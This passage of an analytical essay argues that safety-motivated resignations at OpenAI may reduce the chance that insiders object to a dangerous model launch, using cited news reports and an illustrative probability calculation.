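Even if incidents cause most delays, somebody has to notice them and argue for stopping. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026, Associated Press) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised. Those researchers influenced the launch because they still worked there. If they had resigned in August, they might have reached a larger audience but had less effect on the model.

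Safety resignations can quickly reduce the chance that someone inside a company objects to a dangerous launch. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people know enough to recognise such a launch, and each has an independent 20% chance of objecting forcefully. The chance that at least one objects is 89%. If five leave and the rest are as willing to object as before, it falls to 67%. But the people who leave over safety are probably the ones most willing to object. If the remaining five each have only a 10% chance of objecting, it falls to 41%.

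OpenAI lost at least four safety staff within about two weeks that autumn. Robinson resigned, and the company dismissed three researchers. TechCrunch reported no connection between his exit and the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", so OpenAI also lost someone who could remember how it handled earlier launches.

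Some resignations may give the people who stay more influence. Managers who have just lost a respected colleague have more reason to take the next objection seriously, especially if they expect the objector to leave too. OpenAI can hire replacements quickly, but they will probably take longer to become willing to object, because someone in their first month is unlikely to tell an executive to delay a launch.
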